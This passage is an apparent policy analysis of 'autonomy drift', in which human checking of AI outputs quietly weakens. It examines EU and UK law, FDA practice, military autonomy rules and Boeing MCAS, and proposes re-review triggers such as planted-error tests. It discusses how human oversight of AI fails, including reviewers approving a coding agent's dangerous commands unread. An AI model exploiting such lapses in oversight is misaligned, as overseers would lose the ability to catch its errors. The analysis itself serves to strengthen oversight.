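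It is unclear whether the fifteen-minute setting counts as a substantial modification, even if the first assessment did not cover it, because the hospital could argue that it only configured the system. CERRE describes a similar case in which an employer uses the vendor's own settings to change how hiring software weighs and shortlists candidates. The risks may change even though the code and training data have not, and CERRE asks regulators to clarify whether this is a substantial modification. The Commission had not published its guidelines on the subject when CERRE's paper came out in June 2026.

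The definition of intended purpose adds to the doubt because it rests on the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A hospital that ignores the instructions might therefore be misusing the system rather than giving it a new purpose. But Article 25 implies that deployers can change a system's purpose. The sensible reading is that a deliberate, lasting new use changes the purpose, but a single doctor's shortcut doesn't.

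Once a deployer becomes the provider, the original maker stops being the provider of that particular system. The maker must still help the new provider, which under the July amendment means supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the deployer to tell the maker about the modification. A hospital might not realise that it had become a provider, and the maker might not know that its responsibilities had changed.

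General-purpose AI is an even harder case because it has no first assessment to compare a change with. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its staff a chat assistant. The human resources department ranks job candidates by hand, but some employees start using the assistant to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. At some point the company may be using a high-risk hiring system, although nobody decided to adopt one. If the law treated every such use as high-risk, many ordinary employers would suddenly become providers, but if it treated none as high-risk, an employer could avoid the rules by letting staff get used to working this way instead of buying hiring software.

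An AI agent might enter a high-risk area by itself while carrying out a broader task. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover linked and agentic systems whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps classify the agent, but CERRE thinks Article 25 fits poorly when an agent's own behaviour creates the new purpose, and wants guidance on dividing responsibility between the agent's provider and the company using it.

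### Oversight and monitoring in use

Article 26 covers some of what Article 25 does not. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs, normally for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

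The word "authority" could matter to the nurses in the section on sepsis alerts. A hospital that names a nurse as the overseer but requires a doctor's permission for every override would have trouble showing that the nurse has that authority. A hospital whose doctors confirm potassium doses without reading them might also be in breach if the instructions require a real review. But Article 26 doesn't set a minimum for how long a review must take or how many errors it must catch, so a regulator would probably struggle to prove a breach from a record full of confirmations.

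Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include human oversight, so a provider whose logs record doctors confirming doses within a second should at least ask whether its design still supports oversight. The provider could argue that the screen works as designed and doctors are free to read it, but that argument would be weak if it had known for years that doctors weren't reading the screen.

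Makers are legally responsible for monitoring after sale, but in practice they may depend on hospitals for much of the data. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their approaches, makes this point in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The draft adds that over-reliance on AI may develop over time and escape detection in testing or early use.

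The draft also lists factors that affect whether a device's measured performance is good enough, including whether later checks can catch its errors and whether its output leads to treatment without further clinical oversight. By this reasoning, a 5 per cent error rate might be acceptable for the potassium tool only when doctors judge each dose. Countries can choose whether to use the draft, because it is neither regulation nor guidance.

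### The postponed dates and older systems

The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), set new dates for the high-risk rules, including the duties in Articles 25 and 26:

| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

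The EU's reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also dropped the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The guidance could ask makers to measure how well people are checking outputs, or leave this out.

Many systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before its compliance date, the Act applies to its maker and users only if the system's design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Suppose a hospital buys the potassium tool in 2029, but the maker first sold that model in 2027 and has not redesigned it. The hospital could start sending every order automatically without taking on any of Article 26's duties, because doing so would not change the tool's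 design. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A test based on design is badly suited to autonomy drift, but there is a fair argument for the exemption. Without it, hospitals might have to stop using older devices that work well if the makers did not want to pay for another assessment.

Medical devices might lose some of the Act's protections. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical device law to a part of the Act where most of its requirements would no longer apply directly. Reviewing the proposed reforms, Kolfschooten and colleagues argue that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose most of the safeguards attached to it, including human oversight and monitoring. The July amendment moved machinery law in this way but left medical devices under the main rules.

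However, the amendment allows the Commission to limit particular duties where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. The articles it can limit include Article 14 on oversight and Article 25 on becoming a provider, but not Article 26 on deployers' duties. The effect will depend on how readily the Commission accepts a general duty in device law as equivalent to a specific duty on human oversight.

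### Medical device law and ChestLink

If a notified body has assessed a device's technical documentation, medical device law requires the maker to get that body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. A stricter test applies to older devices that makers still sell under certificates from before the current law. If the design or intended purpose changes significantly, the maker loses that permission and needs a new certificate. For software, official guidance on this test counts it as a significant change when a closed-loop algorithm replaces an input the user had to give. Replacing the doctor's confirmation with automatic ordering seems to fit that description.

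Medical device law also has a rule similar to Article 25 of the AI Act. A person who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. In principle, a hospital that changed the potassium tool in either way could already be treated as its manufacturer, well before the AI Act's rules apply.

More decision support needs outside review in the EU than in the United States. Ratescu, von Mühlenen and colleagues explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software Approach Updated in the U.S* that software that informs diagnosis or treatment is a class IIa device in the EU and needs review by a notified body, whereas some of it is exempt from American device law. A European maker is therefore more likely to have an assessed version to compare later changes with.

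The Lithuanian company Oxipit went through this system to get autonomous software certified. It already sold software that helped radiologists read chest X-rays. In 2022 it announced a separate certificate, in the higher class IIb, for ChestLink, which reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink issues a report only when it finds no abnormality with high confidence, and leaves every other scan to a radiologist. Oxipit planned to test it first on a hospital's past scans, then have radiologists check its reports, and only then let it work alone.

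Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark's Capital Region and published the results in Radiology in 2023. The software correctly withheld a normal report from 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal scans (99.1 per cent). It cleared scans only when its confidence was high, so it cleared just 120 of the 429 normal ones. If it had reported those scans on its own, radiologists would have had about 8 per cent fewer scans to read in the study.

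That saving is modest, and the software did not act on patients' results in the study. But Oxipit had identified the cases in which it wanted to remove the radiologist, and a notified body could examine the evidence for them. Like the second clinic in the breast screening example, a clinic whose radiologists had just fallen into the habit of skipping normal-looking X-rays would have no such evidence.

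### The SCHUFA ruling

Data protection law focuses on the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Such decisions are allowed only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Companies often argue that the article does not apply to them because an employee makes the final decision.

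The Court of Justice of the European Union weakened this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how its scoring worked, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

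The Court reasoned as follows:

1. "Decision" in Article 22 has a broad meaning and can include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

The score therefore counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, an applicant would have to ask the lender how the score worked, and the lender usually wouldn't know. SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain it.

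The court judged the score by its effect rather than by the label "information" or the employee's signature. By similar reasoning, a predicted discharge date could count as a decision if an insurer's staff almost always ended payment on that date. However, the GDPR doesn't govern the American insurers in the earlier section. The ruling also concerned credit, so it is unclear how far it extends to medical scores that influence a doctor.

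It can be difficult to prove that someone drew strongly on a score. Suppose a lender gives 200 applicants a low score and refuses 190 of them. The score made little difference if experienced staff who hadn't seen it would have refused 180 of the same people, but it caused most of the refusals if they would have refused only 60. A court could learn this from a blind review of old applications, but the applicant has no access to them and the lender has little reason to carry out such a review.

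Courts can ease the problem by asking the company to show what its employees did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the credit check had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the company's interests against the customer's.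 The explanation can help a customer challenge the score, but it does not show how heavily the phone company's staff relied on it.

The EU's newer consumer credit directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, avoids much of the problem. It lets consumers ask for human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, so they do not have to prove that a machine alone decided. In general data protection law, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to make automated decisions easier to use for contracts, even when a person could have made the decision.

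Britain is not bound by the ruling and has rewritten its own version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". It also allows more automated decisions than before, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The meaningful involvement test suits autonomy drift, since an employee who clicks without reading should fail it. However, an affected person still has to find out whether the employee was reading.

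### The MHRA's workshops

Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, has discussed autonomy more directly. Its AI Airlock programme lets companies and regulators work through difficult products together. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* covers a meeting on 5 February 2026 about the intended purpose of products built on large language models. Its background section says that substantial shifts, such as increased autonomy or more influence on clinical decisions, "may constitute a change in intended purpose". This could put a product in a higher risk class and require a new conformity assessment. The report summarises a workshop and is not MHRA policy.

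TORTUS, one of the products discussed, listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a class I device, the lowest class, for which a maker can usually certify its own product. Deciding when writing notes becomes clinical decision support is difficult. If a patient mentions chest pain on exertion, for example, the software might record the words, place them under "cardiac symptoms" or suggest a heart scan. Suggesting a scan clearly supports a decision, but the heading is harder to classify because it could influence what the next doctor considers.

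Participants also raised a "reliance bias paradox", in which the accuracy of TORTUS leads clinicians to stop checking its notes. They noted that connecting the software more closely to patients' records could make its errors more serious. If a wrong allergy goes into the record unread, another system might use it to choose a drug.

Numan, an online health care provider, wants its chatbot, Nu, to explain users' blood tests. Nu is a wellness coach, not a medical device, but participants thought it might count as a medical device once it used a person's results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They were unsure whether telling someone that they have low iron would be a diagnosis, as telling them that they are anaemic might be.

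Participants regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease". This distinction is weak because a frightened user may act the same way on either sentence, and a company could avoid regulation by adding "may". The FDA's discussion paper takes the better view that cautious wording does not necessarily make an output less directive. The participants themselves thought simple disclaimers were not enough and that what the product does should decide the matter.

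A second workshop, on 11 February, tested a draft MHRA flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants thought changes that reduced human oversight or increased automation were more likely to be significant, but it remained unclear how to classify them. Participants also worried that small changes to wording or workflow could gradually lead clinicians to exercise less independent judgement.

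The participants' example was an NHS tool that summarises patients' records for clinicians to check and edit. They suggested that shorter review times or less feedback from clinicians might be signs of weaker checking, though clinicians may also get faster with practice. They also suggested that makers could manage a decline in the quality of human oversight as its own category of change, which goes further than the American and EU rules. The report of their suggestions is not MHRA policy either, and they did not settle how large a decline would have to be to count or who would measure it.

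## Which changes should trigger a new review

Participants in the MHRA's workshop did not settle how far human checking must decline before someone has to review a product again. Such a rule needs a re-review trigger, which is a defined event or measurement that obliges someone to reassess a system already in use. Most of the cases in the earlier sections had none.

| Case | Who made the change | Check that weakened | Who could see it | Evidence for the change | New review? |
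|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke triage | Clinicians, the FDA suspected | Reading of the full scan | Hospitals | None for use in diagnosis | No, but a warning and clearer labels |
| Sepsis alerts | Hospitals, by protocol | Nurses' freedom to reject an alert | Hospitals | Mixed accuracy tests; benefits of early treatment | No |
| Dexcom G5 | Patients | Finger-prick before dosing | Patients and Dexcom | Simulations and user tests, after the habit began | Yes, when Dexcom applied |
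| Home-built insulin systems | Patients | Patient's choice of each dose | Patients | Users' own data | Only for Tidepool's version |
| Danish breast screening | The regional programme | Second reading of low-scoring scans | The programme | Simulations, then measured results | By the programme itself |
| nH Predict | naviHealth, according to STAT | Coordinators' freedom to approve more days | naviHealth | None made public | No, but a lawsuit and a Senate inquiry |
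| Utah renewals | Utah and Doctronic | Doctor's approval before dispensing (not yet removed) | Utah and Doctronic | Renewals that doctors still check | Yes, before the software acts alone |
| Claude Code | Users, then Anthropic | Approval of each step | Users and Anthropic | Experiment with paid testers | By Anthropic itself |

In the two insulin cases, the FDA reviewed what patients were already doing only after an organisation asked to offer it openly. Utah was the only case in which an outside body had to agree before anyone removed the check. In the other cases, the people who could see the change had often made it themselves or stood to gain from it, so regulators will probably miss many problems if they rely on those people to report them.

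### Local reassessment or a new submission

In a local reassessment, the deployer retests whether its staff and the software work safely together. If they don't, the deployer can restore the old workflow the same day. In a new submission, the maker asks a regulator to authorise a changed product or use for every customer, which can take months.

If one hospital's night staff have stopped reading the potassium tool's recommendations, a new 510(k) would do little good, because the product is the same and other hospitals may be using it well. If the maker removes the confirm step, a single submission makes more sense than having hundreds of hospitals each assess the same change, which some would do badly. When several hospitals find that their staff are checking the recommendations less, the design is probably part of the cause, and the maker should have to treat the problem as a fault in the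 product.

The table sets out six possible triggers on this basis.

| Trigger | Who must act | Data needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New function or claim | Maker | Release notes, labelling, advertising | New submission |
| Human step removed, or execution made the default | Whoever makes the change | Version history, settings log | Submission by a maker, local reassessment by a deployer |
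| Measured fall in checking | Deployer, with the maker's logs | Planted errors, audits, review times | Local reassessment, and notice to the maker |
| New users, stakes or scale | Whoever extends the use | Numbers and types of users and cases | Submission if outside the label, otherwise local |
| Upstream model update | Maker | Notice of the update, repeated tests | Maker's tests, then a submission if behaviour changes significantly |
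| Fixed expiry date | Deployer, or the authority that gave permission | Results since the last review | Renewal, or a return to closer checking |

### New functions and removed steps

American device law already has a version of the first trigger. It worked for the Dexcom G5 because the company wanted to tell patients they could dose insulin from the monitor's readings. It would not have prompted a review when stroke software was used for diagnosis, because no maker claimed that use. A maker can avoid this trigger by choosing a vague intended use at the start or by leaving a new function out of its advertising.

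Makers can also avoid review by making a product less useful. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues that developers of decision support remove time-sensitive alerts and avoid giving specific probabilities so that the FDA won't class their software as a device. The foundation campaigns for lighter regulation, but the incentive it describes is real. A trigger should therefore depend on how much the software can do without a person, not on whether it gives a doctor more precise information.

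The clearest test for the second trigger is what happens if nobody looks at a case, as set out in the first section's table. A change from "nothing happens" to "the patient gets the dose" should prompt a review, whoever makes it. This rule would have covered the potassium tool's fifteen-minute setting, a sepsis protocol that starts fluids unless somebody objects, and Anthropic's change of default. It would also cover the Danish programme's decision to send more scans to a single reader if the removal of any human reading counted as a trigger. It would not cover doctors who press "confirm" without reading, so a maker could avoid review by keeping the button and making it easier to press, for instance with "accept all".

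The US military already has a similar rule for autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can choose and attack targets by themselves once switched on. The January 2023 directive, U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires senior officials to approve such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, apart from some exempt uses such as supervised defence of a base against sudden attack. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. An ordinary weapon modified to act autonomously also needs the review.

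The directive also binds commanders, whose position resembles a hospital's. They may not use or modify a system outside the exempt uses without specific approval. A weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode counts as autonomous, even if a unit plans to use only the semi-autonomous mode. Similar rules for medical devices would require the potassium tool's maker to justify the automatic setting from the start, and would require a hospital to ask before using the tool in a way the approval did not cover.

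But like the FDA's rules, the directive doesn't account for changes in how people use a system. A weapon whose operator must approve each target remains semi-autonomous even if the operator approves every target without looking. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that officials can also waive the review for urgent military need, and that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review.

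In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No replacement seems to have become public by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the new version should also cover the software that selects targets and directs drones, because the decision to strike increasingly happens there. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the weapons review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the testing office responsible for evaluating the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The cut could leave too little staff time for the reviews that changes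 are meant to trigger.

Boeing's MCAS, software that could automatically push down the nose of the 737 MAX airliner, shows that a review trigger can miss an important change if it tests for the wrong thing. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that Boeing indicated early in development that MCAS would rarely activate, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not review it in detail. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during test flights in 2016. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* reports that it could originally move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by roughly 0.6 degrees, and after the change by roughly 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. It could also activate in more situations. An FAA spokesman said the change triggered no additional safety assessment because it did not affect what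 the agency considered the most critical phase of flight, high-speed cruise.

Boeing did not submit certification documents on the change. According to AIN (2020), FAA flight testers knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they did not. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the FAA started asking detailed questions in January 2019, after the first of two fatal crashes and nearly 20 months after the aircraft entered service.

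MCAS was automatic from the start, and Boeing changed it before the aircraft went into service, so this was not autonomy drift. But the software's authority grew more than fourfold after the first safety assessment, and the FAA's test was based on when the software would act rather than how much it could do. Some FAA staff knew of the change, but the people who needed to reassess it did not. A trigger should therefore specify who receives the notice and has to decide whether to order a review.

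### Measuring a fall in checking

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 4 per cent are wrong. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors at first, but only 15 per cent later. In another scenario, the reviewers stay as careful as they were at first, but the maker reduces the model's error rate to 1 per cent.

| | Careful review | Weak review | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 400 | 100 |
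| Errors caught | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| Errors that take effect | 160 | 340 | 40 |
| Correct overrides, as a share of all outputs | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A manager who sees correct overrides fall from 2.4 to 0.6 per cent can't tell whether harm has more than doubled or fallen by three-quarters. The overall override rate is even harder to interpret, because it also includes correct outputs that reviewers wrongly rejected. If reviewers rejected 2 per cent of the 9,600 correct outputs, they would add 192 overrides, more than three times the 60 correct overrides under weak review.

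The hospital can tell the two explanations apart by planting errors. Someone outside the review team inserts 100 recommendations known to be wrong, using invented patients in a copy of the live system. No planted order can reach the pharmacy, even if a doctor approves it. The team then counts how many the reviewers reject.

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
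| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 23% |

The intervals are far apart, so 100 cases are enough to distinguish careful review from weak review. Dividing the correct override rate by the catch rate also gives an estimate of the model's error rate. If reviewers caught 60 planted errors, the estimate is 0.6% ÷ 0.60, or 1%. If they caught 15, it is 0.6% ÷ 0.15, or 4%. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

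A smaller decline takes much more data to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent, a hospital would need about 390 planted errors in each of two tests. Setting a minimum catch rate in advance therefore makes sense. With a minimum of 50 per cent and 100 planted errors, 60 or more catches would put the whole confidence interval above the minimum, and 40 or fewer would put it below. Anything from 41 to 59 would be inconclusive, and the rule would have to specify what happens then. For a drug that can stop the heart, an inconclusive result should require the hospital to restore closer checking until it has better evidence.

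This trigger would have been the most useful one for stroke triage. A hospital could have planted scans that showed a blockage but produced no alert, and watched whether specialists opened them promptly. The same kind of test could also have shown that the second reader at the hypothetical breast clinic had stopped looking at low-scoring scans. At an insurer, planted cases with predicted discharge dates that were obviously too early would show whether coordinators followed the prediction, but not whether they did so because they trusted it or because they feared missing a target. Anthropic has already run this kind of test on step approval, and its paid testers caught few of the dangerous commands.

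A hospital could easily game such a test by planting absurd errors, such as a dose a hundred times too high, by warning staff beforehand, or by running it only at the start of the day shift. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts than early in a session, so the timing could change the result considerably. Staff who suspect a test may reject everything, so the hospital should also count how many good recommendations they reject. Someone with no stake in the result should choose the cases and the timing.

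Planting errors takes too much work to do every day. Between tests, the hospital can check the maker's logs for a sudden fall in the time doctors spend on each case, and test sooner if it finds one. Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging performance drift by its speed, size, cause and impact, and a hospital could judge a decline in checking the same way. The cause matters most when choosing a remedy. If a staff target has left too little time for each case, the hospital should change the target. If doctors face hundreds of trivial prompts, it may do better to remove most of them and keep the few that matter.

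### New users, higher stakes and upstream updates

A system can become riskier even if reviewers are as careful as before. In the FDA guidance's skin lesion example, the patient-facing version gave the same model to users who could not check its answer. With TORTUS, an error in a draft letter matters more once another program uses the letter to choose a drug. Doctronic would change mainly in scale, from the first 250 checked renewals to the tens of thousands of patients its founders expected.

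Whoever extends the use should have to reassess it. They need to know who now uses the output, what happens because of it and how many cases it affects. Organisations can avoid this trigger by expanding in steps that each fall just below the threshold, so the current use should be compared with the last reviewed use, not the previous month's. To control scale, a rule could limit the number of unchecked cases in proportion to the number of checked ones, which Utah's first stage does not do.

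An upstream update is a change to something the product depends on, such as another company's foundation model. The product's maker should have to repeat its tests before passing the update on to customers. It could still miss a problem if the model's developer calls a large change minor and gives no notice, or if its own tests cover only accuracy.

Changes outside the foundation model should also trigger a new review. The mammography update that tripled the recall rate was to the X-ray machine. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that a hospital's move to a new system of diagnostic codes can change what a model's outputs mean. They also treat a change to the threshold for flagging patients as a form of drift, because it can greatly affect safety.

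Software that continually updates itself has no single update to set off a review, so it would need tests at fixed intervals. The Paragon Health Institute lists failure to deal with such software as one way regulators could get AI oversight wrong. A trigger tied to upstream changes would not have caught any of the cases in the first table, because the important change in those cases was in how people used the software.

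### Expiry dates

A fixed expiry date prompts a review even if nobody has noticed a problem. It would eventually have prompted one for every case in the table, including the G5 while patients were skipping their finger-pricks. Doctronic's agreement was set to expire after 12 months.

The weakness of an expiry date is the wait between reviews. If the system in the example produced 10,000 outputs a month and checking collapsed just after an annual review, an extra 180 errors would take effect each month, or 2,160 over the year. Renewal can also become routine, with a committee approving last year's form without checking it carefully. Requiring new planted-error results for each renewal would make that harder, because the committee would have to explain a poor catch rate.

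Only the permission to skip a human check should expire, while the permission to use the software continues. If a hospital missed its deadline, the potassium tool would go back to waiting for a doctor's confirmation. Shutting the tool down could harm patients because of late paperwork, and managers would then be under pressure to renew it whatever the evidence. For sepsis alerts, the hospital could keep the alerts but stop starting fluids automatically. Returning to manual confirmation would not work where people had already stopped reading what they were confirming, since they would press the button without checking. Those hospitals would need a different workflow, such as asking doctors for their own answer before showing them the software's.

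### Cost and delayed improvements

Reviewing 100 planted cases at two minutes each would take a little over three hours of doctors' time. Designing realistic cases and keeping them from reaching the pharmacy would take much longer, and many hospitals have nobody to do it. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have recommended AI governance committees, testing on local patients and workflows, and continuous monitoring. But according to a JAMA article summarised by OR Manager (2025), these recommendations may be only an aspiration for many hospitals.

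Andrew Menard of Johns Hopkins argues in Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?* that academic centres generally have the people and expertise to monitor AI, and that the real risk lies in smaller places. Brenton Hill of the Coalition for Health AI wants hospitals of all sizes to share governance. A shared library of planted cases would be a good start, although hospitals would have to keep replacing cases that staff had come to recognise. Changing reimbursement to support monitoring could also help. Stanford HAI recommends this because many AI tools won't save hospitals money and proper monitoring can be expensive.

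More reviews could also delay improvements. Paragon warns that poorly targeted rules could keep lifesaving devices off the market, or raise costs where varying outputs do no harm. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's attention to the whole life of a product raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market. Large companies can afford years of monitoring more easily than start-ups can.

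These are good reasons to require a new submission for only a short list of changes. Local reassessment doesn't hold up a maker's update, and a PCCP can cover planned improvements in accuracy. Regulators could also let makers restore or strengthen a human check immediately and file the evidence afterwards. As the potassium example showed, a maker may currently have to wait for clearance before repairing a safeguard that users have stopped relying on.

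Some proposals would go further and replace many submissions with monitoring. The radiology petition that the FDA rejected in April 2026 would have done this for some updates. Scott Mahanty, a radiologist who supported its direction, is quoted in the article Rad AI republished as saying that the only acceptable version was one "with teeth", including minimum requirements for monitoring plans and clear rules on performance drift. Lauren Nicola, another radiologist, distinguished tools whose answers doctors can confirm right away from tools whose answers they can't. That is a sensible basis for deciding how much review an update needs, but only if doctors actually check the answers they can confirm. Planting errors in a tool's answers would test whether they do, which a requirement to monitor accuracy alone would not.

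### Clinical freedom and legal power

The second trigger should apply to standing arrangements, such as a default setting, a protocol or a staff target, and leave individual treatment decisions alone. Doctors may object that triggers would let regulators second-guess their decisions, and that objection would be strong if a review were required each time a doctor used a tool off-label or accepted its advice quickly. Some standing arrangements already restrict clinicians' freedom. For example, a nurse who can't reject a sepsis alert without a doctor's permission would gain discretion if the hospital had to reassess that rule.

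The harder problem is legal power, because the FDA has no general authority to make a hospital test whether its doctors are reading the AI's output. An October 2025 JAMA report recommended expanding the FDA's oversight and developing tools to evaluate AI in clinical settings, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025). Expanded oversight of products would still leave out much of how hospitals use them. The Joint Commission is better placed to require local reassessment, because its inspectors already visit hospitals, but its AI guidance so far consists of recommendations.

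It is even less clear which rules apply to models that hospitals build for themselves. According to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, most academic centres consider their own AI exempt from FDA oversight because they believe it covers only firms marketing across state lines. Similar models can therefore face very different rules. In its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, UC San Diego complains that researchers and AI companies may face more scrutiny than vendors of electronic health records for models that do the same thing.

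Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported his proposal. Gottlieb had earlier warned in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that classing advanced tools as devices could keep them out of medical records systems, where they might be most useful.

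A separate framework could suit models that hospitals build themselves. A hospital that builds its own potassium tool has the software's logs, the medication records and the patients' later blood tests, so it doesn't need a vendor's data to measure how often its reviewers catch the tool's errors. But it can also remove the confirmation step without telling anyone. Congress could allow a lighter initial review for these tools and, in return, require hospitals to report if they remove that step and to publish the results of their planted-error tests.
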